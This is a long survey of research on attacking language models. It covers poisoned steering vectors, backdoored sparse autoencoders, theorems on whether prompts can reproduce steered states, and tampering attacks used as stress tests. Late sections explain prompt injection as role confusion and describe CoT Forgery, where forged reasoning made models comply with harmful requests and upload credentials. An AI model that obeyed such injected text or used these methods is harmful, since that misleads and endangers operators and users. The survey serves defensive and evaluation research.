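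Yan and colleagues audited eight steering libraries and found that none checks a digital signature or a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals whether a file has changed. Four of the libraries can run code hidden in a file when they load it, and an attacker who can run code on the operator's machine has little need for a steering vector. Signatures would stop a third party from tampering with an honest author's file, but a dishonest author could still sign a poisoned one.

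Sparse autoencoders, which supplied the feature vectors in *The Rogue Scalpel*, can carry an attack too. Their encoder turns a hidden state h into a long list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and their decoder rebuilds an approximation of h from that list:

z = E(h), ĥ = D(z)

Researchers often use only the features z, to see what a model is representing. An operator can also steer the model by editing z and replacing the activation h with the decoder's output ĥ, which every later layer then works from.

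In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) retrained the decoder so that a model writing code would add a harmless line that prints "Hello World". They left the language model and the encoder unchanged, so anyone inspecting the features for a given hidden state would see the same features as with the original autoencoder.

They tested one layer at a time in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. At the median layer, the models inserted the line in 88% to 92% of programming tasks, and they never inserted it with the original autoencoders. A conditional version, meant to act when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not 2023, was much less reliable. At one layer of Gemma it behaved as intended on 98.6% of tasks, but the median across layers was 9% to 14%, depending on the model.

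Standard quality measures often changed little, so they are a poor way to screen for this attack, although one Qwen autoencoder visibly deteriorated. The attack also faces a practical obstacle, because even the original autoencoders for Llama cut its pass rate on programming tests from 68% to a median of 20%, and few operators would run a coding assistant that performed so poorly. Ahlers and colleagues recommend signing files and comparing the combined system's output with that of a trusted version on varied prompts, but they did not test either defence.

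### How this attacker differs from a prompt injector

| | Poisoner of steering files | Prompt injector |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Studies a copy of an open model, then needs an operator to install the file | Needs the assistant to read a text |
| Persistence | Can affect every conversation until the operator removes the file | Usually affects only conversations that include the text |
| Who suffers | The operator, users who receive manipulated answers, and people harmed by what the model helps others do | Usually the user whose assistant reads the text |
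| Useful checks | Known sources, vectors made from trusted data, broad tests of the steered model | Separating data from instructions, hard limits on the assistant's actions |

Poisoned vectors and prompt injection mostly need different defences. A filter on incoming text cannot detect a poisoned vector, because the prompts are clean, and signing vectors does not stop malicious instructions in an invoice. Limiting what the assistant can do helps in both cases, because the limits apply whatever caused the model to misbehave.

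An attacker could also combine the two attacks. Aidakhmetov and colleagues targeted only refusal, and none of these studies measured whether a poisoned vector makes a model more likely to obey an instruction in a tool result. An attacker might design a vector to do this, and an operator who downloads a vector to defend against prompt injection would be an obvious target.

None of these papers documents a real incident; the researchers made all the poisoned vectors, plugins and autoencoders themselves. By contrast, criminals are already putting prompt injections in phishing emails. The market for shared steering files is still small, so attackers have little reason to poison them. But the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because Yan and colleagues found that the libraries do not monitor hidden states for anomalies or keep auditable logs.

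## Whether a prompt can reproduce a steered state

Suppose an operator steers an assistant until it forwards a bank statement. Someone sending the assistant an email might be able to find words that produce the same hidden states in the unmodified model. If such words always existed, every successful steering attack would also reveal a vulnerability to text. Mishra and colleagues proved that words producing exactly the same states almost surely don't exist. Researchers disagree about how much an exact match matters.

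### Why steered states miss every prompt

A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so in principle one could list all prompts, shortest first. Each prompt produces one hidden state per token at a given layer, so one could also list all the states that prompts can produce, which means the set of those states is countable, even if it is infinite. The set of all real-valued vectors is uncountable, so nearly all of them are states that no prompt can produce.

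At the first token, adding a random vector v to a reachable state h almost surely gives a state that no prompt can produce. The result is another reachable state h′ only if v equals h′ − h exactly, which has probability zero for a random draw. Because there are only countably many pairs of reachable states, the probability that v equals the difference between any pair is also zero. This is harder to show for later tokens, because attention carries the effects of steering forward. It is harder still for a difference-in-means vector, which comes from the same weights as the states and might align with them.

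The proof therefore treats the hidden states as functions of the model's weights. A function is real-analytic if, around every point, it equals its Taylor series (an infinite sum of powers). Unless such a function is zero everywhere, its zeros have measure zero, so a random draw has zero probability of landing on one. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area. Transformers consist of sums, products, exponentials and other analytic operations, so their hidden states are analytic in the weights θ.

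Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, used this to show that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token, a property called injectivity. For two prompts s and s′, they considered the squared distance between the states:

D(θ) = ‖r(s′; θ) − r(s; θ)‖²

Because D is analytic, Nikolaou and colleagues only had to construct one set of weights for which it is not zero. This shows that the weights that make the two prompts collide have measure zero, so random initialisation has zero probability of choosing them. Training doesn't lead to them either, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot collapse a region with volume into a set with none. They also compared 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model.

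Mishra and colleagues added the steering vector to this distance. With r̃ for the state the model computes when the earlier tokens have already been steered, it becomes

G(θ, v) = ‖r(s′; θ) − (r̃(s; θ) + v)‖²

They then dealt with three kinds of vector.

- **Random vectors.** Setting v = 0 turns G back into D, which is not zero everywhere. G is therefore not zero everywhere either, and a random choice of weights and vector almost surely gives no match.
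- **Difference-in-means vectors.** Such a vector is a weighted sum of hidden states, so it is analytic in θ too. It cannot be set to zero at will, so Mishra and colleagues constructed weights that keep the two states apart, for instance a model whose output depends only on a token's position. They had to assume that the contrast examples vary in length and that no position holds the same token in all of them.
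- **Adversarial vectors.** An attacker can choose v to be exactly the difference between two states and so force a match at one token. At the next token, the same vector almost surely fails.

Taken literally, the assumption about tokens is false for chat models, because their templates open and close every prompt with the same markers. This gap looks repairable, since whatever both sets of examples share tends to cancel in the subtraction. The adversarial result also requires the same vector to be added at every token. An operator who can vary the vector can replace each state with the corresponding one from another prompt, so that the steered states match that prompt's states at every token.

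A related theorem shows how much it matters that prompts are made of text. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved that someone who can feed a transformer arbitrary input vectors, instead of the embeddings of real tokens, can almost always produce any final hidden states. They made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model was trained. They note that the theorem does not apply directly to attacks through prompts, and that an input may exist without anyone being able to find it.

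### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues looked for prompts that reproduce a steered state in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each vector.

The first method was SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until one produces the observed state, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. SipIt recovered all the original prompts from their natural states, but on steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

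This failure to find a matching prompt is weak evidence that none exists. At the first position, the model can reach only as many states as there are tokens in the vocabulary. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so it cannot find a match that needs a paragraph of text in front.

When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead of an exact match, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model then answered it in its ordinary way. This held even at high doses. The geometry makes that likely, because a steered state h + v is closer to another token's state h′ than to h only if

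v · (h′ − h) > ½ ‖h′ − h‖²

In other words, the vector must move the state more than halfway towards h′. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a refusal vector will usually be almost perpendicular to the difference between two tokens. So we can still identify the user's words from the steered state, but this is little evidence about whether other text could have the same effect on refusal.

The second method allowed longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request, a known way of jailbreaking a model. With 32 to 64 examples, the Llama model often complied. But its hidden states at the request and answer were further from the steered ones than with no examples, and the distance grew as examples were added. On Qwen and Gemma, the distance also grew, but only slightly.

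Mishra and colleagues conclude that the two attacks have a similar effect but work differently. However, distance over the whole hidden state is a blunt way to measure this. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, where the first encodes the tendency to refuse and the second encodes everything else about the context. The natural state is (2, 0), and steering changes it to (0, 0). A prefix of 64 examples might produce (0, 5). The prefix has removed as much of the tendency to refuse as steering did, yet its state is 5 away from the steered state, while the natural state is only 2 away. Long prefixes change hidden states for many reasons unrelated to refusal, so a prefix of 64 harmless examples would be a fairer baseline.

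Some smaller experiments also failed to find a prompt that matched the steered state. An automatic prompt optimiser eventually produced a prompt telling the model to repeat the steered answer, but the model still refused. In another test, Llama copied a steered answer word for word from its prompt, but its hidden states did not align with the steered ones, so different states gave identical output. Optimised "soft" prefixes of up to 15 vectors did not reproduce the steered answers either. These vectors need not correspond to any token, and the theorem doesn't cover them. This last failure may be due as much to the difficulty of the search as to the lack of a prefix that works.

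### What an exact miss leaves open

A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Lying outside a countable set is a weak property, because a point outside the set can still be arbitrarily close to members of it.

Injectivity also applies to ordinary prompts. "Summarise my unread email" and "Please summarise my unread email" almost surely produce different hidden states, so neither prompt can reproduce the other's internal behaviour if that requires an exact match. This does not mean that a model vulnerable to one wording is safe from the other.

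Real computers also lack the infinite precision that the proof requires. A hidden state in gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 entries, so it holds 46,080 bits if each entry is stored in 16. Choosing one token out of 201,088 takes about 17.6 bits. Possible prompts of more than about 2,600 tokens therefore outnumber possible states, and some of them must produce the same state. Such collisions seem rare in practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports none in large sets of prompts at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover rounding, although their experiments gave similar results on a Llama model compressed to 4 bits.

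They also leave open whether steered states lie close to reachable ones. The evidence since then is mixed. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared mean steering vectors with the changes that occur naturally when a model goes from one answer to another. The vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in one model and 26 times as long in another. They had little effect when shrunk to natural size, so successful steering in these two settings went far outside the range of natural changes. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) similarly finds that, in simple tasks such as counting forward from a weekday, adding a fixed vector leads away from the surface on which natural states lie.

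A large distance at one layer may not persist in later layers, however. According to *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), natural states sit in separate basins, and successive layers pull a disturbed state back into one of them. On this account, steering works by pushing a state from one basin into another. If that is right, text would only have to lead to the same basin as steering does, without matching the steered state or even coming very close to it.

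The most direct test is *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). It searches for a 20-token string that, when appended to a prompt, brings the hidden states just before the answer as close as possible to steered ones. The resulting text reproduced the steering vector's effect without any edits to the activations. This is compatible with the theorem, since the match is approximate and covers only a few positions, but it shows that an approximate match can be enough to reproduce the effect. An attacker who has a copy of the model can use the same method to turn a steering vector into text.

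Different states can also produce the same behaviour without being close to each other, so an attacker does not have to reach one particular state. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector made a negligible difference to the formality, politeness and sentiment of two models' output.

### The case that prompting and steering are equivalent

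Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that examples in a prompt and steering vectors both change how strongly a model "believes" in a concept, such as a persona it should adopt. Examples act as evidence, while steering shifts the prior, the belief held before any evidence. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, their model is

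log(p / (1 − p)) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the dose and N is the number of examples. The constant b is the model's initial inclination, a is the strength of the steering vector, and γ and α determine how quickly the evidence builds up. Each new example usually counts for less than the one before.

If a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the persona becomes more likely than not without steering after more than 36 examples (√N > 6). A dose of 1 lowers this threshold to 16 examples, and a dose of 2 lowers it to 4. Steering and examples are interchangeable in this formula, and each unit of dose has the same effect as raising √N by 2.

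Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, and up to 128 examples. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for probabilities at steering doses left out of the fitting, and 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona takes over. The formula fails at high doses, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

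This is good evidence that an amount of steering can substitute for a number of examples, at least for simple choices between two answers. But Bigelow and colleagues measured only the answers. Any two influences that add up on this scale would fit the formula, regardless of their effect on the hidden states. Mishra and colleagues call the theory a useful abstraction and object only to the idea that the mechanisms are the same.

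In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treated an instruction in the prompt as a form of steering. They ran the same answer through the model with and without the instruction and subtracted the hidden states to get the vector that the instruction added at each token. These vectors varied greatly in length between tokens, unlike a constant steering vector. Instructions to be sycophantic had strong effects at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could turn sycophantic or not, and hardly any effect elsewhere.

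They then measured how well different kinds of steering imitate a prompt:

relative error = ‖Δ_prompt − Δ_steering‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

An error of 0 is a perfect imitation, and 1 is no better than leaving the model unsteered. In Llama-3.2-3B, constant steering at one layer scored above 1 at that layer, so it moved the states further from the prompted ones. In later layers the error fell below 1, which fits the idea that a model partly corrects disturbed states. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained vectors for every layer, whose strength depends on the token. From layer 10 onwards, these brought the model closer to the prompted states than a paraphrase of the prompt did.

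Steering can imitate a prompt more closely than a paraphrase does, but only when it is trained to. Heyman and Vandeputte started from a prompt known to work and built steering to match it. An attacker sending an email would have to do the reverse and find a prompt that matches steering known to work. The imitation is also imperfect, since Gemma-2-9B followed 86% of formatting instructions when they were in the prompt and at most 72% under steering alone.

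Steering and prompting are also only partly equivalent in the behaviour they produce. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared them on Llama-3.1-8B and found similar scores for personality traits (91 for steering, 88 for prompting) and misaligned behaviour (71 and 69). For imitating public figures, however, steering scored 51 and prompting 89. Apparently, a steering vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but is poor at supplying facts.

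Mishra and colleagues proved that prompted and steered states are never identical, and Bigelow and colleagues showed that a common formula can often predict the answers. Both findings can be true of the same model, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. For the attacks described earlier, most of which add one constant vector at one layer, the evidence favours a real difference at that layer but does not show that the difference protects anyone.

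### What follows for threat models

Steering may put a model into states far from any that text produces, so a successful steering attack does not prove that an email could cause the same misbehaviour. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend that safety tests report vulnerability to prompts and vulnerability to steering separately.

Even if a prompt cannot reproduce a steered state, a prompt injection can still succeed. For example, an attacker who hides instructions in an invoice only needs the assistant to call the tool that sends email, and any hidden state that leads to that call is enough.

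One of Mishra and colleagues' own experiments shows this. They attacked seven models through text alone, by making the answer begin with a word typical of compliance. This jailbreak requires control over the start of the answer, which the sender of an email does not have. By design, it does not reproduce the steered states. In six of the models, it still got past refusal on 77% to nearly 100% of harmful requests, compared with 98% to 100% for steering. These rates are probably too high, because the researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and by that measure some models complied with about half the requests without any attack. The text attack never worked on the seventh model, which had undergone latent adversarial training, but steering worked 91% of the time.

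## Whether activation attacks predict prompt attacks

An activation attack can be a useful test of a model's vulnerability to hostile prompts even if no prompt reproduces the hidden states it creates. It only has to work best on the same models as hostile prompts do. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds across 65 versions of one model in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

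Testers who search for harmful prompts can only find a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, because someone else may find a prompt that causes worse behaviour. A stronger kind of attack might warn of prompts that nobody has found yet. This idea comes from structural engineers, who design buildings for loads several times heavier than they expect.

### Recovering suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues studied 65 models, all derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge, in this case biology with possible uses in weapons. They saved eight checkpoints from each method and added one model that other researchers had released. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing scores 25%, and the original model scored 70%. They measured an attack's success by how much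 it raised a model's score.

Five attacks changed only the prompt. Four were automatic searches for effective wording, including GCG, and the fifth was a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The other six tampered with the model:

- **Activation attacks.** The embedding attack altered the starting vectors of a fixed introductory sentence, and the latent attack altered that sentence's hidden states at layer 5. Both limited the length of the change.
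- **Weight attacks.** Pruning removed the 15% of weights that mattered least. Benign fine-tuning trained the model on Wikipedia text. Two further attacks fine-tuned it on biology papers, one by changing all the weights and one by training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter.

Fort's perturbations forced the model to produce one particular output. Che and colleagues instead required each attack to work on any question, so that it could not just contain the answer.

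The unlearning method with the best overall score cut the model's result to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it to only 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to its original level. Someone who tried only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### Three numbers for each model

The results form a table with 65 rows, one per model, and 11 columns, one per attack. Principal component analysis looks for a shorter description of such a table. It gives each model i a few scores s and each attack j a matching set of weights w, chosen so that

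success_ij ≈ average_j + s_i1·w_1j + s_i2·w_2j + s_i3·w_3j

Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. If the 11 attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three components would have accounted for about 27% (3/11). Che and colleagues infer that the attacks exploit related mechanisms and that a few numbers capture most of the differences in robustness between models.

The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks. Che and colleagues report centring the columns but not rescaling them, so the fine-tuning attacks, which had the largest effects, count most. If two fine-tuning columns had a standard deviation of 0.15 and the other nine had 0.04, three components would explain 78% of the variation even if all 11 attacks were unrelated. The first component mainly separated the two biology fine-tuning attacks from everything else.

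Among the individual attacks Che and colleagues tested, prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks generally correlated less strongly, both with prompt attacks and among themselves. But when the attacks were grouped by similarity, the activation attacks were closer to the prompt attacks than the two kinds of biology fine-tuning were to each other. Classing both activation attacks and fine-tuning as "tampering" therefore hides a real difference between them.

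### What the activation attacks predicted

Models that were more vulnerable to the embedding and latent attacks, pruning, or benign fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Che and colleagues don't treat these correlations as formal tests, because eight checkpoints from the same training run are far from independent.

Part of the correlation may also come from how Che and colleagues measured success. Any attack can recover more from a checkpoint that has lost 40 points of its score than from one that has lost 5. If one attack always recovered a tenth of the lost knowledge and another four-fifths, their gains would correlate perfectly across checkpoints, even if the attacks worked in completely different ways. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models with better unlearning scores, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

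They also asked whether tampering attacks add anything for an evaluator who already has some prompt attacks. They fitted a formula that uses the results of a few attacks to predict the highest success rate any prompt attack would reach on a model. To make the test realistic, they evaluated the formula on unlearning methods it had not been fitted to. With three attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised R², the share of variation explained, from 0.77 to 0.82. The combination with the smallest error was two prompt attacks and the embedding attack.

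This gain is modest and may be partly an artefact. Five prompt attacks give 10 possible trios, and adding six tampering attacks gives 165. Che and colleagues compared the best trio from each pool, and because the larger pool includes every trio in the smaller one, its best can't be worse. They argue that the gain is more likely to be an underestimate, because real attackers may invent prompts that differ more from known ones than these prompt attacks differed from each other. That is plausible, but this experiment can't confirm it. Tampering attacks did not consistently help predict the average success of prompt attacks, as opposed to the highest.

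### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

Fine-tuning on biology papers also helped set a cautious upper estimate of how often prompt attacks could succeed. The estimate was the success rate of the better of the two fine-tuning attacks, which matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, recommends testing with fine-tuning attacks even for closed models, whose users can only send text.

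An upper estimate can be correct without helping anyone choose between models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open models, and at least one attack made each model highly compliant with harmful requests while largely preserving its abilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst scores for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all lay between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning breaks nearly every model, so it can't show which of these would resist prompt attacks better.

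The embedding attack was comparatively weak against models of that size. An activation attack is therefore a poor substitute for fine-tuning when a cautious estimate is needed, and it could be useful only for ranking models. Hossain and colleagues did not compare those rankings with the results of prompt attacks.

### A private attack and a different task

As a harder test, research team members from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked the 65 models with a prompt attack that they kept private from their co-authors. The correlations were weaker than before. Pruning and benign fine-tuning still predicted the results, but the activation attacks no longer did so reliably. Fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the private attack on 60 of the 65 models.

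Che and colleagues then changed the questions as well, using the institute's biology test. After they controlled for each model's ordinary WMDP-Bio score, most tampering attacks correlated only weakly with the new results. They conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks.

Even the format of the questions can affect the results. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove much of the hazardous biology. Latent attacks raised these models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly well, but did not work when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks had taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so an attack on one of Che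 and colleagues' models could raise its score from 26% to 46% without recovering any knowledge of biology.

The activation attacks also did not clearly predict jailbreaks. Che and colleagues ran similar experiments on nine versions of Llama-3-8B, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one deliberately uncensored. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but tampering did not reliably correlate with the five prompt attacks. Nine models are too few to settle the question, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to reach the usual threshold for significance. Tampering did correlate with Cascade, a private multi-turn attack by the company Haize Labs.

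### Why the hidden states need not match

Mishra and colleagues' theorem is about the hidden states of a single model, whereas a stress test compares many models. Failures under activation attacks and prompt attacks could have a common cause, such as how thoroughly training suppressed a behaviour.

In a variant of the boundary model, each language model has a margin, which is its distance from the boundary. A prompt attack pushes the language model towards misbehaviour by an average of 1 unit and an activation attack by an average of 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. An attack succeeds if its push exceeds the margin.

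| Margin | Prompt (push of 1) | Activation attack (push of 3) | Activation attack (push of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 16% | 100% |

The first two attacks rank the models in the same order, although the calculation doesn't require them to produce the same hidden state. The activation attack also separates the two most robust models more clearly, whereas a tester who tried 100 prompts on each might see no difference.

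The last column shows what happens when an activation attack is too strong. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a practical example, in which unrestricted embedding attacks essentially always succeeded, whatever the defence. Limiting the length of the change was not a solution, because the successful attacks had barely altered the embeddings' length or direction. The researchers instead let the attacker change only a fraction of the entries in each embedding, for example 112 of 3,584 for Gemma 2 9B. A tester therefore has to choose an attack strength at which some models fail and others don't.

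Some evidence suggests that jailbreak prompts and steering move hidden states in similar directions. *LatentBreak* (2025) found that typical jailbreaks shift harmful requests towards the region of harmless ones in Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, much as some steering vectors do. However, the paper's own attack, which replaces words in the request, succeeded with hardly any shift. This analysis was preliminary and based on inspecting plots, but it suggests that a single margin can't cover every prompt. A defence can also widen the margin against only one kind of attack. For example, the latent-trained model resisted Mishra and colleagues' text attack but not steering.

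### Other model families and a cheaper test

Che and colleagues used only models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks on 33 open models, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Phi models. For each of 300 harmful requests, they tried 727 prompts from six kinds of text attack and counted a success if any prompt worked.

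They then checked whether tests that need less compute would rank the models in the same order. Across families, the embedding attack had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full set of text attacks, where 1 means an identical order. This is much better evidence for using activation attacks as a stress test than Che and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, which covered nine models.

But sending the harmful requests unmodified did even better, with a rank correlation of 0.94. They usually succeeded less than 5% of the time, yet the small differences between models were enough to rank them. On one high-end GPU, the full set of attacks took about 29 minutes per request, the embedding attack 5 seconds and the plain request 1 second. The embedding attack ranked models better only when the tester used fewer than 50 requests, since a robust model may not fail on any plain request in such a small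 sample. Its success rate also had a more linear relationship with that of the full set of attacks, which helps in estimating how vulnerable a model is. To be useful, an activation attack therefore needs to predict better than plain requests do, and for ranking models it often didn't.

Later work supports the low-dimensional account without using activation attacks. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) placed 79 models from many providers on a two-dimensional map according to their answers. A model's position correlated with how often jailbreaks succeeded against it, even when the map was based on answers to harmless questions.

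A few numbers can describe most differences between models without revealing the weakness that an attacker will use. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on 10 models and found extremely uneven success, even on newer models that resisted most of them. O'Brien and colleagues compared two defences and found that filtering the training data worked better against GCG, while disrupting hidden states on hazardous topics worked better against prompts containing example answers. Robustness also depends on how an operator sets up a model. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), changing only the system prompt, in ways unrelated to safety, substantially altered the success of the same attack.

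### The missing test for prompt injection

None of these comparisons included indirect prompt injection. No published study appears to rank models by both activation attacks and planted instructions. Che and colleagues' difficulty with a new biology test is a reason for caution, because prompt injection is a much bigger change of task. Their attacks had to recover knowledge that training had suppressed, whereas a prompt injection can misuse an ability the model is supposed to have, such as an email assistant's ability to forward a bank statement.

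The closest evidence comes from *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), which replaced late-layer hidden states during prompt injections with average states from cases in which the model had resisted. At layer 30, averages from direct attacks reversed the model's compliance in 96.5% of cases, 54 percentage points more than averages from harmless prompts did. These tests used types of attack that had not contributed to the averages. For indirect injections, the replacement worked in up to 95% of cases, but the test covered only 40 cases and the result depended strongly on which examples supplied the average. The experiment shows that late hidden states can control whether a model obeys an injection, but not that models whose hidden states are easy to manipulate directly are also more vulnerable to prompt injection.

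To test directly whether activation attacks predict prompt attacks, researchers could take a few dozen models from different families and measure how strong an activation attack must be before each one follows an instruction in a tool result. They would then rank the models by this strength and compare the ranking with attack success rates on a benchmark such as AgentDojo, taking benign utility into account. They should also include simple, unoptimised injections as a baseline, because in Beyer and colleagues' experiments the equivalent baseline for jailbreaks needed less compute than the activation attack and ranked models better.

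## Prompt injection as a mistake about who is speaking

Like any text a model reads, an injected instruction changes the model's hidden states. If it changes them the way a steering vector would, prompt injection is steering through text, and findings about altered activations are directly relevant to it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, give a detailed account of how this could happen. They argue that a model obeys an instruction hidden in a web page or an invoice because its hidden states represent the instruction as the user's own words.

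### Role probes and userness

Special tokens called tags mark who wrote each message in a chat model's text. They divide the text into roles: system, user, assistant, tool and, in models that reason before they answer, chain of thought. If a model processes other text as the user's, that text gains the user's authority.

Ye and colleagues trained probes to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. Ordinary conversations would have made poor training data, because user messages have user tags and also sound like users, and a probe could learn either. They instead took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped each passage in the tags of every role in turn. The words were identical, so only the tags' effect on the hidden states could tell the roles apart. At each layer the probe computes

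P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

Here h is the hidden state of one token in the passage, w_r is a learned direction for role r, b_r is a constant, and the sum runs over all the roles. A token's userness is its probability for the user role. Its toolness, systemness and CoTness are its probabilities for the tool, system and chain-of-thought roles. A passage's score is the average over its tokens, usually at a middle layer.

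The comparison between two roles is linear in the hidden state:

log(userness / toolness) = (w_user − w_tool) · h + (b_user − b_tool)

Adding a vector in the direction w_user − w_tool to the hidden state therefore raises userness relative to toolness. Any wording that moves the hidden state in that direction has the same effect.

### Wording against tags

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes. The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b scored 85% CoTness with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. They then took 200 real conversations and put them inside tool tags, as happens when an attacker plants a user-like command in a tool result. The user-written text kept most of its userness:

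| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

They conclude that style overrides tags. The tags still have some effect, though it is often hard to see in percentages near 100. In Qwen3-30B, tool tags cut the ratio of userness to toolness from about 20:1 to about 4:1, and in gpt-oss-20b from over 1,000:1 to about 9:1. The tag pushes the hidden state towards "tool", but the wording pushes it harder towards "user". This is a problem for the email assistant, because the application controls the tags but the attacker controls the wording.

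Position also affects systemness. In gpt-oss-20b, a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens into a conversation had only 5% systemness, far less than untagged text at the beginning.

### Predicting which attacks succeed

To test whether these readings matter for behaviour, Ye and colleagues devised an attack called CoT Forgery. It adds text that imitates the model's reasoning and concludes that a request is allowed. Six OpenAI models complied with 0% to 4% of harmful requests under standard jailbreaks and with about 60% on average under CoT Forgery. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. Rewording the same argument in ordinary prose cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, and in gpt-oss-20b it cut the forged text's CoTness from 79% to 29%. Over 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% for the texts with the lowest CoTness to 90% for those with the highest.

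Forged reasoning made prompt injections more effective, as well as jailbreaks. The researchers had an agent summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to upload a file of credentials. The plain command succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% on the other models. With forged reasoning, it succeeded 56% to 70% of the time.

The cleanest test kept the injected command fixed and varied only the text around it. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 versions of that text, some claiming that the command came from the user, some that it came from a tool, and others making no claim about its source. They ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b and measured userness only on the command's tokens. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

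Userness might simply reflect what the frame claims, so they fitted a formula that includes both:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 · userness + 0.84 (if the frame claims the user) − 0.64 (if it claims a tool)

When a frame claims that its text comes from a tool, the formula predicts 10% success at a userness of 0.1 and 55% at 0.5. Userness therefore carries information beyond the claim, such as the effect of small formatting differences.

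The evidence for newer models is similar but weaker. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probes to measure systemness in 2,000 attacks on each of two models. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt; guessing gives 0.5. Systemness had an AUROC of 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for unsuccessful ones on Qwen3.6-35B, and 0.80 and 0.76 on Gemma-4-26B. A measure of how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction identified successful attacks better, with an AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma.

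### Thermometer or lever

A probe can predict obedience without measuring what causes it. Mogford, a professional red-teamer, compares such a probe to a thermometer, which shows who has a fever but cannot cure anyone. Mogford reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b in June 2026 and published them on the forum LessWrong.

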